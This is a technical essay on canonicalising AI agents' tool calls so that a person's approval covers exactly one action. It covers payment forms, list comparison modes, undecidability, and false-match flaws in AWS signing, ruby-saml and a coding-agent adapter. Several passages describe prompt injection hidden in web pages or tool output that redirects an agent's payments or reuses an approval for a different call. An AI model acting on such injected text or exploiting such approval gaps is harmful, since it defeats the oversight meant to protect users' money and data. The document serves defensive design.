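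Zhu and Wang argue that equality of the canonical effect e is necessary but not sufficient, because one route may set additional defaults or trigger different behaviour at the sink. The condition on the change Δ can catch these differences. For example, a sharing dialog and a programming interface might both normalise to "give Ana read access to this repository", while the dialog also allows Ana to invite other people. That extra permission would appear only in Δ. This second check is useful, but if the person who wrote the profile left invitations out of both e and Δ, both conditions hold and the false match remains.

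Neither definition alone accounts for the passage of time. Zhu and Wang's compares two actions that could be taken from the same state, so it can't establish that a call approved on Monday will do the same thing on Tuesday. Their protocol separately checks at execution that the relevant state is unchanged. Similarly, a deliberate second transfer with identical arguments differs from the first because it starts from an account that already holds $500 less.

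### Why no program can compare every pair of calls

Many agents have a tool that runs code. To decide whether two calls to it are effect-equivalent, a canonicaliser would have to decide whether two programs do the same thing, and no general procedure can do that. The proof uses the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever.

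Assume that somebody has built a perfect equivalence checker. Pick any program Q and write these two calls:

```python
# Call X
simulate(Q)              # Q can reach nothing outside the simulation
delete("customers.db")

# Call Y
while True:              # runs forever and changes nothing
    pass
```

If Q finishes, X deletes the customer database and Y does not, so their effects differ. If Q never finishes, X never reaches the deletion, so neither call changes anything and their effects are the same. We could therefore use the checker's answer for X and Y to determine whether Q finishes. Since this works for every Q, the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. Fixing the starting state doesn't avoid the problem, because the same argument holds in any state where the database exists.

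Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result to program behaviour in general. If a property concerns what programs do rather than how they are written, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether that program has it. Having the same effect as a given tool call is one such property.

The theorem still allows a checker to be right about a great many pairs of calls, and it allows one that sometimes gives no answer. With a time limit, such as a host that stops every call after ten seconds, a checker could in principle run both programs on copies of the system and compare the results. But the comparison would hold only for the copied state, and a company cannot copy its bank's systems to test a payment.

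A tool like `transfer_funds` avoids the problem because its arguments contain no program. The canonicaliser only has to examine three fields and perhaps look up the payee in a table. Zhu and Wang's reference profile contains only operations of this kind. It has 12 families of effects, such as sending a message or deleting a document, each available through five interfaces, for a total of 60 routes. One of the interfaces is the command line, but the profile accepts only registered commands whose options a program has already parsed. Zhu and Wang do not try to assign a meaning to free-form shell programs. They recommend that shell access either expose a limited set of typed operations or stay outside the profile.

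Declared families of effects make equivalence decidable only by refusing the inputs to which Rice's theorem applies. This may matter little for an agent that sends messages and books meetings, but it excludes most of what a coding agent does, because a coding agent does much of its work through shell commands and scripts. An operator could still bind an approval to the exact text of a script and a known starting state, but the agent would then need a new approval whenever it reworded the script.

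The restriction can also weaken as people add features. Zheng and Yang's prototype recognises one kind of permitted change between different values, replacing an alias with the address it stands for. They expect real deployments to need rules for tasks such as currency conversion and schema mapping, and they warn that a general-purpose language for such rules would raise problems of soundness and decidability. If a rule can contain arbitrary loops, comparing the results of two rules again means comparing two programs.

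### Who decides which differences matter

In all of these designs, people decide what counts as the same effect before the agent makes its call. In Zhu and Wang's system, an authority publishes the profile, and someone has to supply and audit the projection Δ for each family of effects. EffectMatch relies on the application's developer to declare which objects an action may touch, which changes it may make and what must stay unchanged. For the experiments in *Beyond Approved Actions*, the researchers wrote these specifications by hand. Zheng and Yang count their registry of permitted changes among the components a deployment must trust, because a rule that overlooks a security-relevant field would let an attacker alter that field unnoticed.

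Software could instead try to infer which differences matter, and *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives some idea of the error rate. It classes an argument as "authority-bearing" if changing the value can change whom the call acts for, the recipient, the resource or the authority to execute. The researchers declared these roles in a table alongside the schemas for the four tools in the main experiments, but for tools with no such table, their method has to infer the roles from argument names and context. On 150 arguments from six third-party connectors, it missed 25.9% of the authority-bearing ones. If a canonicaliser dropped every argument that this method classed as unimportant, it would give the same form to calls with different recipients or resources.

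Even a correct table may not suit a different purpose. The declared roles for the calendar tool mark the participants as authority-bearing and the date as content, which is reasonable for a defence against attackers who insert their own addresses. But a canonicaliser that used the same table and ignored all content would give otherwise identical meetings on Tuesday and Friday the same canonical form.

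A language model could judge each pair of calls as it comes up, as in the test with "NYC" and "New York". A wrong judgment in that test slightly distorts a score, but one made before a call to a payment service could release money. The model's judgments of separate pairs may also not form an equivalence relation, in which case no canonical form could reproduce them.

*Faramesh* places canonicalisation before the authorization decision and describes it as independent of policy. This separation lets policy writers ignore different spellings of the same call, but it gives whoever designs the canonical form a good deal of influence over the policy. If the form for email omits whether a recipient is visible or hidden, no later rule can forbid hidden recipients, because the program that applies the rule never receives that information.

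## What must a trusted canonical form for a tool contain?

A canonicaliser for one tool is largely a set of decisions about that tool's arguments: which to keep as they are, which to rewrite and which to refuse. Payments call for nearly all of these decisions. Suppose a tool called `schedule_payment` is more flexible than `transfer_funds`. It accepts a supplier's name in place of an identifier and words such as "tomorrow" in place of a date, and the caller may leave out the currency and the account to debit. On Tuesday 8 December 2026, an agent working for an employee in New York makes this call:

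```json
{
  "name": "schedule_payment",
  "arguments": {
    "payee": "Acme",
    "amount": "500.00",
    "date": "tomorrow",
    "reference": "INV-1042"
  }
}
```

A good canonicaliser would turn it into a record like this:

```json
{
  "action": {
    "operation": "schedule_payment",
    "principal": "user-17",
    "source_account": "acct-1001",
    "payee_account": "acct-7741",
    "amount_minor": "50000",
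    "currency": "USD",
    "date": "2026-12-09",
    "reference": "INV-1042"
  },
  "context": {
    "schema_version": "payments-14",
    "session": "s-88"
  }
}
```

The host serialises the `action` part with JCS or a similar scheme and hashes the result. It stores the `context` part beside the digest. Only the operation and the reference come straight from the call. Everything else depends on rules, which rely on data that somebody has to keep correct.

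### Building the payment form

The program begins with a strict parser, which rejects duplicate field names and any number it would have to round, because no later step can recover information that a lenient parser loses. But the strict parser also rejects some calls whose meaning is obvious, such as one with a stray comma after the last field, and the agent has to send them again.

The program next checks the call against the tool's schema, and it needs proof that it has the right schema. Someone who could replace the schema could declare `payee` to be a display label, and a canonicaliser that leaves out labels would then give payments to different suppliers the same form. Xu and colleagues therefore rely on authenticated schemas, which only a trusted publisher can issue. Authentication prevents tampering, but it cannot correct a schema that was wrong when issued.

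The program should refuse any call that contains a field the schema doesn't list. If it left the field out of the canonical form but the payment service acted on it, calls with and without the field would have the same form. This is a nuisance when the service adds a harmless new field, because every call that uses it fails until someone updates the schema.

The call leaves out the currency. The schema's default is US dollars, so the program fills in `USD`, and the call now matches calls that state `USD`. This works only if the payment service applies the same default. If the service uses the currency of the payee's account, and Acme's account is in Canadian dollars, the form would describe a payment in US dollars while the service made one in Canadian dollars. The host can avoid this by sending the service the completed call, which leaves no default to apply.

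The program replaces `"Acme"` with `acct-7741` by looking up the name in the company's supplier register, so calls that use the name and calls that use the account number get the same form. The approval also stays attached to one account if someone edits the register later. But anyone who can edit the register before the approval can redirect the money, so the approver's screen should show the account as well as the name. A lookup that returned the closest name would be even riskier, since it might merge Acme Ltd with Acme Supplies.

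Resolving `"tomorrow"` requires a clock and a time zone. At 20:00 on Tuesday in New York it is 01:00 on Wednesday in UTC, so a server that works in UTC would schedule the payment for Thursday. The program should use the employee's time zone and write `2026-12-09`. Fixing the date prevents an approval for "tomorrow" from being reused on other days. But if the agent repeats the call after midnight, "tomorrow" becomes 10 December and the call no longer matches the approval. The gateway of Kodathala and colleagues avoids this by storing the pending call and letting the agent retry with the call's identifier.

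For the amount, the program follows Hopley's advice and converts both `"500.00"` and `"500"` to 50000 cents. The number of decimal places depends on the currency, so 500 becomes 50000 in US dollars, 500 in yen and 500000 in Kuwaiti dinars. A program that multiplied every amount by 100 would turn a payment of ¥500 into one of ¥50,000. The program should also refuse an amount with more decimal places than the currency has, because rounding `"500.004"` to 50000 would make it match an approval for $500.00. That rule also rejects `"1.500"`, which an American would read as 1.5 and a German as 1,500.

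The canonical form must include the employee's identity and the account to debit. The identity has to come from the authenticated session, because an agent could write any name into an argument. The account comes from trusted settings if the call omits it. Without these two fields, one employee's approval would also cover the same call by a colleague, and an approval to pay from the operating account would also cover a payment from the payroll account.

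But too much detail about who is acting causes missed matches. If the digest covered the session, it would change whenever a second agent took over the task, even though the payment was the same. Including the schema version in the digest also causes missed matches, because the same payment looks new after every schema update, even one that only corrects a description. Leaving the version out of the record entirely is unsafe, though, since a field might mean cents in version 14 and whole dollars in version 15.

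Xu and colleagues solve this by splitting the record in two:

```
action identity     σ = (Pᵤ, h_c, hₐ, R)
execution context   χ = (Pₑ, S, T, vₚ, vₛ)
```

The first part identifies the user Pᵤ and the target resource R, with two values, h_c and hₐ, that bind the operation and its complete arguments. The second part identifies the context: the session, the task, the program that executes the call, and the versions of the policy and the schema. The system checks both parts before execution and refuses a call whose context doesn't fit. A change of context never creates a second authorization, so the system has to update or narrow the context of the existing record, or ask the user to confirm again.

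At any of these steps, the program may find a value it can't resolve, such as a name that two suppliers share, or "next Friday", which people use for two different days. It should refuse the call, and the refusal must not become a canonical form. If the program returned an empty record for every call it couldn't resolve, and the host hashed that record, all the refused calls would have the same digest, so an approval for one would match all the others.

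Finally, the host should send the payment service the canonical values, as the executor does in Xu and colleagues' system. If the service received "Acme" and "tomorrow", it would have to resolve them again and might arrive at a different account or date.

*Mandate Evidence Specification v1* (2026), a draft format for signed user authorizations, defines a canonical form for payments. The form lists the merchant, the items and the total with its currency, and the user's signed authorization includes its digest. Before a purchasing tool runs, the software must check that the actual transaction has the same digest. Currency codes must be uppercase, and the digest excludes timestamps, session identifiers and null values.

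The draft represents amounts as decimal strings without unnecessary zeros, so `"500.00"` becomes `"500"`. Unlike minor units, this format needs no table of currencies, but the rule doesn't exclude amounts such as `"500.001"` dollars. Read literally, the instruction to strip leading zeros would also turn `"0.50"` into `".5"`. Many programmers would write `"0.5"`, which has a different digest.

Its choice of fields causes both kinds of error. The unit price is optional, so two descriptions of the same purchase can have different digests. There is no field for the account to debit, so a purchase on the company's card and the same purchase on the employee's own card have the same digest. The signed authorization identifies the user, but that doesn't distinguish the cards when one user has access to both.

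### The fields that EU payment law requires

European law already specifies some of what a payment approval must cover. The rule, Article 5 ("Dynamic linking") of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017), applies when a customer authenticates a remote electronic payment, for example by entering a code from a phone.

Article 5 requires that the payer be made aware of the amount and the payee, and that the authentication code be specific to both. The code that the bank accepts must correspond to the original amount and to the identity of the payee the payer agreed to. Any change to the amount or the payee must invalidate the code. Both are therefore mandatory fields, but the regulation lets the bank decide how to represent a payee.

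That choice caused practical trouble because some hardware devices that generate codes have only number keys, while European bank account numbers (IBANs) often contain letters. Somebody asked the European Banking Authority (EBA) whether a code could cover only the digits. The EBA's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* allows a bank to include a meaningful part of the IBAN, or none of it, provided that the four demands are still met.

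A bank could tie a code to the payee without including any of the IBAN, by storing the full payee with the pending payment on its own server and issuing a code that works only for that stored payment. If the bank instead calculates the code from the IBAN's digits alone, dropping the letters is a canonicalisation, and two IBANs that differ only in their letters produce a false match. Such pairs are uncommon, because every IBAN contains two check digits that also depend on the letters. The bank still has to make sure that changing the payee invalidates the code.

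Batches of payments raise a further problem. According to the EBA's *Dynamic Linking for batch payments*, the code for a batch must be specific to the total amount and to every payee, and changing, adding or deleting any IBAN must invalidate it. The rule does not mention the amount that each payee receives. Compare two batches:

| | Supplier A | Supplier B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved batch | €300 | €200 | €500 |
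| Altered batch | €1 | €499 | €500 |

If a canonical form contained only the total and the payees, it would be the same for two batches that divided the total differently. A bank can prevent this by including each payee's amount, and anyone who designs a batch tool for an agent should do the same. Showing the batch to the payer is harder, because a digest can cover thousands of payees but, as a questioner pointed out to the EBA, making a person aware of them all is impractical.

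The two fields in Article 5 are too few for an agent's payment tool. A customer who pays through a bank's website usually chooses the account to debit, but an agent may have access to several accounts and choose one itself. The date can also matter if paying early would leave too little money for salaries.

### Lists: sequence, set or multiset

Many tools take lists, and JCS always preserves their order. Whether that is right depends on the argument. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes Neural Cryptographic Services, a system in which each argument has its own rule for equality. An employee signs a series of instructions in advance, and the system releases them one at a time. It allows a tool call only if the call's arguments satisfy the instruction just released.

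The system has three comparison modes. *Sequential* comparison requires the bytes to be equal and suits web addresses and identifiers, where a single character can change the meaning. *Set* comparison ignores order and checks only which items are present. It suits collections such as the people who may read a document, because granting Ana access twice has the same effect as granting it once. *Multiset* comparison also ignores order but counts how often each item occurs. Weng and colleagues recommend it for records that can legitimately repeat, with itemised invoices as their example.

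Suppose an employee approves an invoice for two chairs at $200 each and a lamp at $100. The supplier has listed each chair on its own line, so two lines are identical. The table compares that approval with four later calls:

| Lines in the later call | Total | Sequence | Set | Multiset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chair, chair, lamp | $500 | match | match | match |
| lamp, chair, chair | $500 | no match | match | match |
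| chair, lamp | $300 | no match | match | no match |
| chair, lamp, lamp, lamp | $500 | no match | match | no match |

Only multiset comparison gives the right answer in every row. Set comparison reduces the approved invoice to "chair, lamp", so it matches all four calls. Adding the total to the canonical form would stop the third call from matching but not the fourth, in which the company pays the same $500 for one chair and three lamps. Sequential comparison avoids these false matches but makes the employee approve the invoice again if the lamp moves to the top.

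A canonicaliser can implement all three modes before it serialises the call. For a sequence, it leaves the list unchanged. For a multiset, it encodes each line deterministically and sorts the lines by their bytes. For a set, it does the same and then deletes repeated lines.

Even a multiset misses some matches. An order with one line for two chairs means the same as an order with two lines for one chair each, but their multisets differ. The canonicaliser could combine lines for identical products first, if the tool doesn't treat the lines separately for delivery or tax. Some lists of payments must keep their order. If an account holds $500 and an agent submits transfers of $400 and $300, the bank may carry out whichever comes first and reject the other.

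*Mandate Evidence Specification v1* preserves the order of items in a purchase. This is stricter than an invoice requires.

Weng and colleagues' experiments show that exact comparison can stop an attacker from changing arguments. In 85 test cases, text hidden in a tool's output was meant to make the agent call the intended financial tool with a different amount or destination. Without a defence, the attack succeeded every time with GPT-4o-mini and in 51.8% of cases with DeepSeek-Chat. Exact matching of the JSON arguments reduced both rates to zero.

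Exact matching may also have blocked some useful work. On 30 office tasks with no attack, the average score for partial completion fell from 32.8% to 26.9%, and the agent fully completed four tasks instead of five. Weng and colleagues attribute the loss to stricter argument binding. Choosing a more suitable mode for each argument might recover some of it, but they did not test the three modes separately, so the case for multisets rests on examples like the invoice rather than on measurements.

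### One schema for every tool

Writing a separate form for every tool takes a lot of work. *Faramesh* proposes a common schema, the Canonical Action Representation, for everything from refunds to software deployments. Its four-stage pipeline begins with the agent's raw proposal, which may be a tool call, a protocol message or ordinary English. A parser extracts the details that matter for execution and discards the agent's explanation. A normaliser then applies the schema, fills in defaults, replaces words with terms from a fixed vocabulary and orders the fields. Finally, the system serialises the result and hashes it.

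The schema has seven fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Actor | the identity for which the agent acts |
| Target | the system or domain that the action affects |
| Operation | a verb from the fixed vocabulary |
| Resource | the specific object |
| Parameters | the normalised arguments |
| Blast radius | a category for how much the action could affect |
| Context | the environment and other relevant conditions |

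This checklist is useful, and it includes the actor, which a plain hash of the arguments would omit. But each tool still needs its own rules. In the payment example, the amount, currency and date would all go under "Parameters", and someone would still have to write the rules for cents and time zones.

*Faramesh* illustrates the schema with three requests to deploy a payments service to production. One is an English sentence. The other two are tool calls that use different field names, and one says "release" where the other says "deploy". All three receive the same canonical form. Neither the requests nor the form specifies a version of the service, so if the newest build changes, the same form could describe a different deployment unless something else in the record identifies the build.

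Merging different names requires an alias map, a table that lists which names mean the same thing. For example, it might treat `billing` and `svc_billing` as one service, and `prod` and `production` as one environment. *Faramesh* assumes that a deterministic alias map is part of the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for it to be secure. Determinism ensures that the map gives the same answer every time, but not that the answer is correct. A map that replaced `billing-test` with `billing` would also be deterministic, but an approval to deploy to the test service would then cover the real one.

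#### The missing invariant

A canonicaliser that conforms to *Faramesh* must satisfy four invariants:

1. **Uniqueness:** every executable action has exactly one canonical form.
2. **Equivalence collapse:** proposals with equivalent effects have the same form.
3. **Determinism:** field order, defaults and other differences in representation do not change the form.
4. **Binding:** cryptography ties each decision and execution to the identifier of a particular form, and the system can replay the decision under the same policy and state.

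A program that returns the word "action" for every call satisfies all four invariants. Every call has exactly one form, equivalent calls have the same form, the result never varies, and the system can tie each decision to the digest of "action" and replay it. However, an approval for a $500 payment would also match a call that deletes a database.

The invariants cover only one direction of the "exactly when" that defines a correct canonicaliser. The other direction needs a condition of its own:

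**If Canon(x) = Canon(y), then x and y have equivalent effects.**

*Faramesh* makes a claim close to this after the deployment example, stating that "any semantic mutation yields a distinct" form. But that sentence comments on the example and is not one of the invariants that an implementation must satisfy.

*Faramesh* later gives a formula stating that two proposals with the same canonical form are equivalent. Here "equivalent" means only that the canonicaliser groups them together, so the formula also holds for the program that always returns "action" and does not supply the missing condition. *Faramesh* also excludes any guarantee that the canonical form accurately reflects an action's real-world consequences. An engineer could therefore meet every stated requirement and still build a canonicaliser with serious false matches.

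#### A lost space and a lost field

The printed trace in *Faramesh* shows how easily a canonicaliser can discard information. Three proposals ask to send the same short email. The second merely changes the order of the fields. The third has two further differences, which disappear:

| | Third proposal | Canonical form |
|---|---|---|
| Message body | `"ok "` | `"ok"` |
| Extra field | `"meta":{"x":null}` | absent |

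The printed form also lacks an actor, despite the seven-field schema. If the printed form is complete, two employees who send the same email get the same digest.

A space at the end of an email's body hardly matters to a person reading it, but a tool that sets a password must keep the space, because `"ok "` and `"ok"` are different passwords. File names need the same care, since Linux can store two files whose names differ only by a final space. If someone has already computed a checksum for text that the tool publishes, the checksum will no longer match once the space is removed. A canonicaliser may remove trailing spaces from an argument only if the author of its rules has established that the tool ignores them there.

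The extra `meta` field is harmless if the email tool ignores it. But another tool, or a later version of the same one, might use the field to add hidden recipients or delay the message. Even a null value can have an effect, since in some tools it deletes stored data. Faramesh also uses the digest to suppress duplicates, so giving two different requests the same canonical form could make it drop the second as a repeat.

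The harm that lost details can do depends on what the tool receives. In one passage of *Faramesh*, the authorization boundary forwards the canonical action to execution. If the tool gets only that version, the email goes out without the space or the extra field, so the approval covers exactly what happens. The agent's request has still been changed, which would be a problem if the altered text were a password, but the tool does only what was approved. In another passage, the component that makes the decision stays out of the data path. If the tool instead receives the agent's original call and only the digest of the canonical form is checked, an approval for the plain email also covers the version with `meta`, whatever `meta` contains. A canonicaliser can safely discard a detail only when the tool ignores it or the host removes it from the call before the tool runs.

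## How can a canonicalisation error let an approval be used for a different action?

When a canonicaliser drops a field that the tool acts on, an approval for one email can also fit an email with extra recipients. Every false match works in this way. Let a be the call that a person approved and b a call with a different effect, and write H for the hash function. The system has stored the digest H(c(a)) with the approval. When b arrives, the system computes H(c(b)) and compares:

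```
c(a) = c(b)            the canonicaliser gives both calls one form
H(c(a)) = H(c(b))      equal inputs have equal digests
the check accepts b    its digest is the approved one
```

A stronger hash function would not prevent this. The best general method for finding two different inputs with the same SHA-256 digest takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, but an attacker who knows of a false match doesn't need to search. Signatures don't prevent it either, because if the user's phone signed the digest of a, the signature is equally valid for b.

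An attacker could exploit a false match by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. The agent first proposes the harmless call a, a person approves it, and the agent then sends b. This can also happen by accident if the agent retries a call with slightly different wording that changes what the tool does but not the call's canonical form. Both cases require the tool to receive b itself, not just its canonical form.

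Released agent products have applied a person's approval for one operation to a materially different one, as Kumar found in *Loopjacking* (2026).

False matches are hard to rule out because a canonicaliser is designed to treat some different calls as the same, and a false match occurs when it ignores a difference that matters. The error can be in the rules for a particular tool, as when comparing invoice lines as a set merges repeated lines, or in the more ordinary code that prepares a call for hashing.

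### Arguments joined with spaces

Zhou's system CATP checks calls from two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. For each agent, a small program called an *adapter* rewrites the call as a record in a common format, and CATP hashes the record. A command can reach the adapter as a list of arguments, each of which can contain spaces. The Codex adapter joins the list into one string, with a space between arguments.

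Consider two commands that copy files into a folder called `backup`:

| | Call a | Call b |
|---|---|---|
| Argument list | `["cp", "my file", "backup"]` | `["cp", "my", "file", "backup"]` |
| Files copied | one, named `my file` | two, named `my` and `file` |
| After joining | `cp my file backup` | `cp my file backup` |

If clients can read the `backup` folder, an employee might approve call a after checking that `my file` contains nothing confidential. The same approval would cover call b, which copies two files the employee has never opened. The joined string has three spaces, and each could be a boundary or part of an argument, so 2³ = 8 different lists produce it. Most of the eight are useless (one would run a program named `cp my`), but the number doubles with every space, so a command with ten spaces has 1,024 possible lists.

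Zhou demonstrated the error with `printf`, a command that prints its arguments. One list held the single argument `a b`, and the other held `a` and `b` as separate arguments. Run directly, the commands printed `a b` and `ab`. The adapter gave both the same normalised action, and CATP computed the same digest for both. As a control, Zhou changed the normalised action and got a different digest, which confirms that the hashing worked and that the adapter had lost the distinction. Both installed versions he tested behaved this way.

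Zhou wrote the two inputs himself and did not show that current versions of Codex would send the adapter such lists. The experiment therefore shows a fault in the adapter but not a working attack on Codex.

Joining the arguments also helped CATP enforce a prohibition. In another test, Zhou gave each adapter nine kinds of input, including a destructive `rm -rf` command written as a list. The policy had a rule against that command, but the rule could only check strings. The Codex adapter joined the list into a string, so CATP blocked the command. The Claude Code adapter left the list unchanged, so CATP allowed it. (Claude Code currently sends shell commands as strings, so this gap has no effect in practice.) To avoid both this missed match and the false approval match caused by joining, a system can check the rule against the joined string and hash the original list.

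All 18 results matched Zhou's predictions from the source code. This is good evidence that he understood how the adapters behave, but a test of this kind cannot reveal a fault in the intended behaviour.

Better checks after hashing do not fix a canonicalisation error. Zhou also tested the program that verifies CATP's signed receipts on 13 cases with known answers. It initially got eight right. In the other five, it accepted a validly signed receipt whose decision, tool, timestamp, reason or rule differed from the log entry it referred to. After Zhou added the missing comparisons, the program got all 13 right. But comparing a receipt with its log entry cannot distinguish the two `printf` commands, because the normalised action in the log would be the same for both.

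### Names and values without separators

A program that keeps every argument separate can still lose the boundaries between them when it turns them into bytes. Amazon Web Services (AWS) made this mistake in an early method for signing requests. Percival (2008), in *AWS signature version 1 is insecure*, describes how the customer's program split the request into names and values, sorted the pairs by name, and joined everything without separators. The program then computed the joined string's HMAC, a digest that only someone with the secret key can produce, and sent it with the request as a signature.

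Without separators, the pair (ab, c) and the pair (a, bc) both become `abc`. The number of parameters can change too, as in Percival's examples:

```
foo=bar               ->  foobar
foob=ar               ->  foobar

foo=bar&fooble=baz    ->  foobarfooblebaz
foo=barfooblebaz      ->  foobarfooblebaz
```

The last two lines are more dangerous because they let someone hide a whole parameter inside a value. Percival imagined a website that stored documents with Amazon and let its users add tags to them. A malicious user could submit a long tag that began with an ordinary word and continued with the names and values of the parameters needed to change the document's owner. The website would sign a request to add one odd-looking tag. If that request travelled over an unencrypted connection, the user could capture the signature and attach it to a second request, in which the hidden text appeared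 as separate parameters. Both requests would produce the same joined string, so Amazon would accept the signature and change the owner.

The website had authorized a tag with its signature, but the same signature also authorized a change of ownership. The attack would still have worked if Amazon had replaced SHA-1, the hash function inside the HMAC, with a stronger one.

Percival reported the problem on 1 May 2008. Amazon announced a new version about seven and a half months later, after updating its servers, documentation and client libraries. *Enigma rotors* (2008), a blog post, notes that the first drafts of OAuth, a standard for giving one application access to another, had a similar fault.

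Version 2 restored the separators. According to Amazon's *Creating a Canonicalized Query String*, the program first encodes every name and value, replacing all characters except unaccented letters, digits and four punctuation marks with numeric codes. Only then does it put `=` between each name and value and `&` between pairs:

```
two parameters:   foo=bar&fooble=baz
one parameter:    foo=bar%26fooble%3Dbaz
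```

In the second line, the value is the text `bar&fooble=baz`, with `&` encoded as `%26` and `=` as `%3D` so that nobody can mistake them for separators. If the program had added separators without encoding the values first, both lines would have been the same and a variant of the attack would still have worked. Version 2 also signs the request's method, the server's name and the path, so a signature for one server isn't valid for another.

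The current method, Version 4, also encodes names and values separately, and it adds a hash of the request's body. It still deliberately gives some different requests the same canonical form. AWS tells programmers to replace consecutive spaces within a header value with a single space, which is harmless if no service treats the extra spaces as meaningful. For S3, its storage service, the instructions put the fixed text `UNSIGNED-PAYLOAD` in place of the body's hash, so uploads that differ only in their contents have the same canonical form. A signature made this way covers an upload's destination but not its data. If an agent's approval worked like that, the agent could upload any file to the approved location.

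#### The same mistake in a payment

The documentation for *TupleHash128* in PyCryptodome, a Python cryptography library, gives an example of how joining strings could go wrong. Suppose a bank authorizes a deposit by hashing the word "deposit", the amount and the user's name, all joined together. A deposit of 100 for the user `joe` becomes `deposit100joe`. If somebody registers the name `000joe`, a deposit of 100 for that user and a deposit of 100,000 for `joe` both become `deposit100000joe`, so they have the same hash.

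One remedy is to write the length of each string in front of it, so that (ab, c) becomes `2:ab1:c` and (a, bc) becomes `1:a2:bc`. *SHA-3 Derived Functions* (Kelsey, Chang and Perlner, 2016), a US government standard, defines TupleHash, a hash function that includes the length information automatically. The programmer supplies a list of strings and never has to join them.

JSON's quotation marks and commas also show where each string begins and ends, so `["ab","c"]` and `["a","bc"]` are different texts, and JCS keeps them different. But JCS protects only what a program puts inside the JSON, and a digest often has to cover several things, such as the tool, the arguments and the user. If a program serialises only the arguments with JCS and then appends the other parts without separators, different combinations can again produce the same bytes, and so the same digest.

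Papers often don't specify how the parts of a hash input are joined. Xu and colleagues compute a key for each permitted use of an approval as H(ν ‖ j ‖ tool), where ν identifies the stored approval, j is the number of the use, and ‖ joins the parts. If a programmer joined them as plain text, the inputs for the twelfth use of approval `r1` and the second use of approval `r11` would both begin with `r112`, and for the same tool the two uses would have the same key. The formula is fine if ν always has the same length or if the encoding marks where each part ends.

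### Two parsers that disagree

Both errors above happen because two different calls produce the same bytes. An approval can also go wrong with a single text if the program that checks it and the program that uses it interpret it differently. In 2025, researchers disclosed two flaws of this kind in ruby-saml, a library that lets people log in to a website through another organisation's login service, such as their employer's.

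The login service sends the website an XML document called a SAML response. XML, like JSON, is a text format for structured data. GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* explains how the parts of a response depend on one another:

```
assertion      gives the user's name
digest value   is the hash of the canonicalised assertion
SignedInfo     contains the digest value
signature      covers the canonicalised SignedInfo
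```

To verify a response, the website has to check that the signature shows the login service approved this SignedInfo, that the SignedInfo contains a digest value, and that the digest value matches the assertion naming the user. If any of these conditions fails, the signature does not establish who the user is.

The library used two XML parsers, REXML and Nokogiri. It took the assertion and the SignedInfo from Nokogiri but the signature and the digest value from REXML. The parsers could build different structures from the same document, and GitHub Security Lab reported that they could return different parts of it for the same query. An attacker could therefore write a document in which the signature check and the digest check were unconnected. The library verified a genuine signature over a genuine SignedInfo, then compared a forged assertion with an unsigned digest value. The two matched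 because the attacker had calculated the value from the forged assertion.

Each check was correct for the data it received, and the hash function and signature were sound. But anyone with one valid signature from the right login service could log in as any of its users. GitHub found that GitLab, a widely used service for software projects, was vulnerable to the attack.

Tool calls can fail in the same way. If the host checks a call with parser p and forwards the original text t to a payment service that reads it with parser q, the check covers c(p(t)) but the service carries out q(t). p(t) and q(t) can differ if t repeats the payee field or if one parser rounds the account number. Even a perfect canonicaliser can't prevent this, because it never receives the action the service carries out.

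GitHub's explanation of the flaw suggests a fairly small repair. The check would have been secure, even with two parsers, if the library had read the digest value from the SignedInfo it had already extracted to verify the signature. Likewise, after verifying a document, a program should take information only from the exact part it verified. Version 1.18.0, released on 12 March 2025, fixed the flaw but kept both parsers because removing one would have broken other people's software.

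Another flaw in older versions of the library let the program carry on after canonicalisation failed. According to *CVE-2025-66568 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, the canonicaliser could return an empty string when it received invalid XML, and ruby-saml then hashed the empty string. All inputs that failed in this way therefore had the same canonical form. The advisory reproduced by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer security centre, warns that if the login service had ever signed an empty string, an attacker might be able to reuse that signature to get in.

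### What the remedies can repair

#### Unambiguous encoding and argument boundaries

An unambiguous encoding never writes two different pieces of data as the same bytes. It would have prevented the flaw in AWS's Version 1, but it would not help CATP, which already hashes JSON with sorted keys. The adapter reduces the argument list to a string before CATP serialises the command, so the encoder receives the same string for both calls.

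The adapter has to keep the boundaries between arguments. If the agent sends a list, the simplest way is to pass it through unchanged. Often the agent sends a line of shell text instead, such as `cp "my file" backup`, and the arguments depend on how the shell parses it. The text `cp *.txt backup` has no fixed argument list, because the shell replaces `*.txt` with the names of the matching files in the folder. For shell text, the system can hash the line exactly as the agent wrote it, along with the identity of the shell and the current folder. A list and a line that do the same thing will then have different digests, so the person may have to approve the same command twice.

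#### Recomputing the form at the sink

The system can also compute the canonical form again just before the action takes place. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* uses this method. When the system authorizes an action, it issues a ticket containing the digest of the action's canonical effect. Before the sink acts, the system normalises the action again and refuses it if the digest has changed. This catches any change to the arguments that the normaliser can detect. It also handles disagreeing parsers, as long as the system computes the second form from the parsed data the sink is about to use, not by parsing the text again.

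Recomputing the canonical form doesn't catch a false match in the canonicaliser, because the same faulty rules give the same answer the second time. Under AWS's old method, Amazon verified an HMAC by rebuilding the joined string from the request it received. It rebuilt the string correctly from the malicious request and got the same string the website had signed.

Zhu and Wang's ticket system limits the damage by tying each ticket to one route. If an agent gets a ticket for sharing a file through a graphical interface and then tries to use it on the command line, the system cancels the ticket, even if both routes normalise to the same effect. The agent has to ask for a new ticket because the command line may parse its input differently or have different defaults. Two commands on the same route could still wrongly share a form. The paper's proofs exclude this case by assuming that every normaliser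 keeps the security-relevant effect and that the encoding is unambiguous. The first assumption excludes the error in CATP's adapter, and the second excludes the error in AWS's Version 1. Zhu and Wang also planted 720 faults in a test of the normalisers. The test caught all of them, but there could be other faults that nobody thought to plant.

Recomputing can even introduce an error if the sink canonicalises something that is already in canonical form. A second pass should change nothing:

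**c(c(x)) = c(x) for every call x.**

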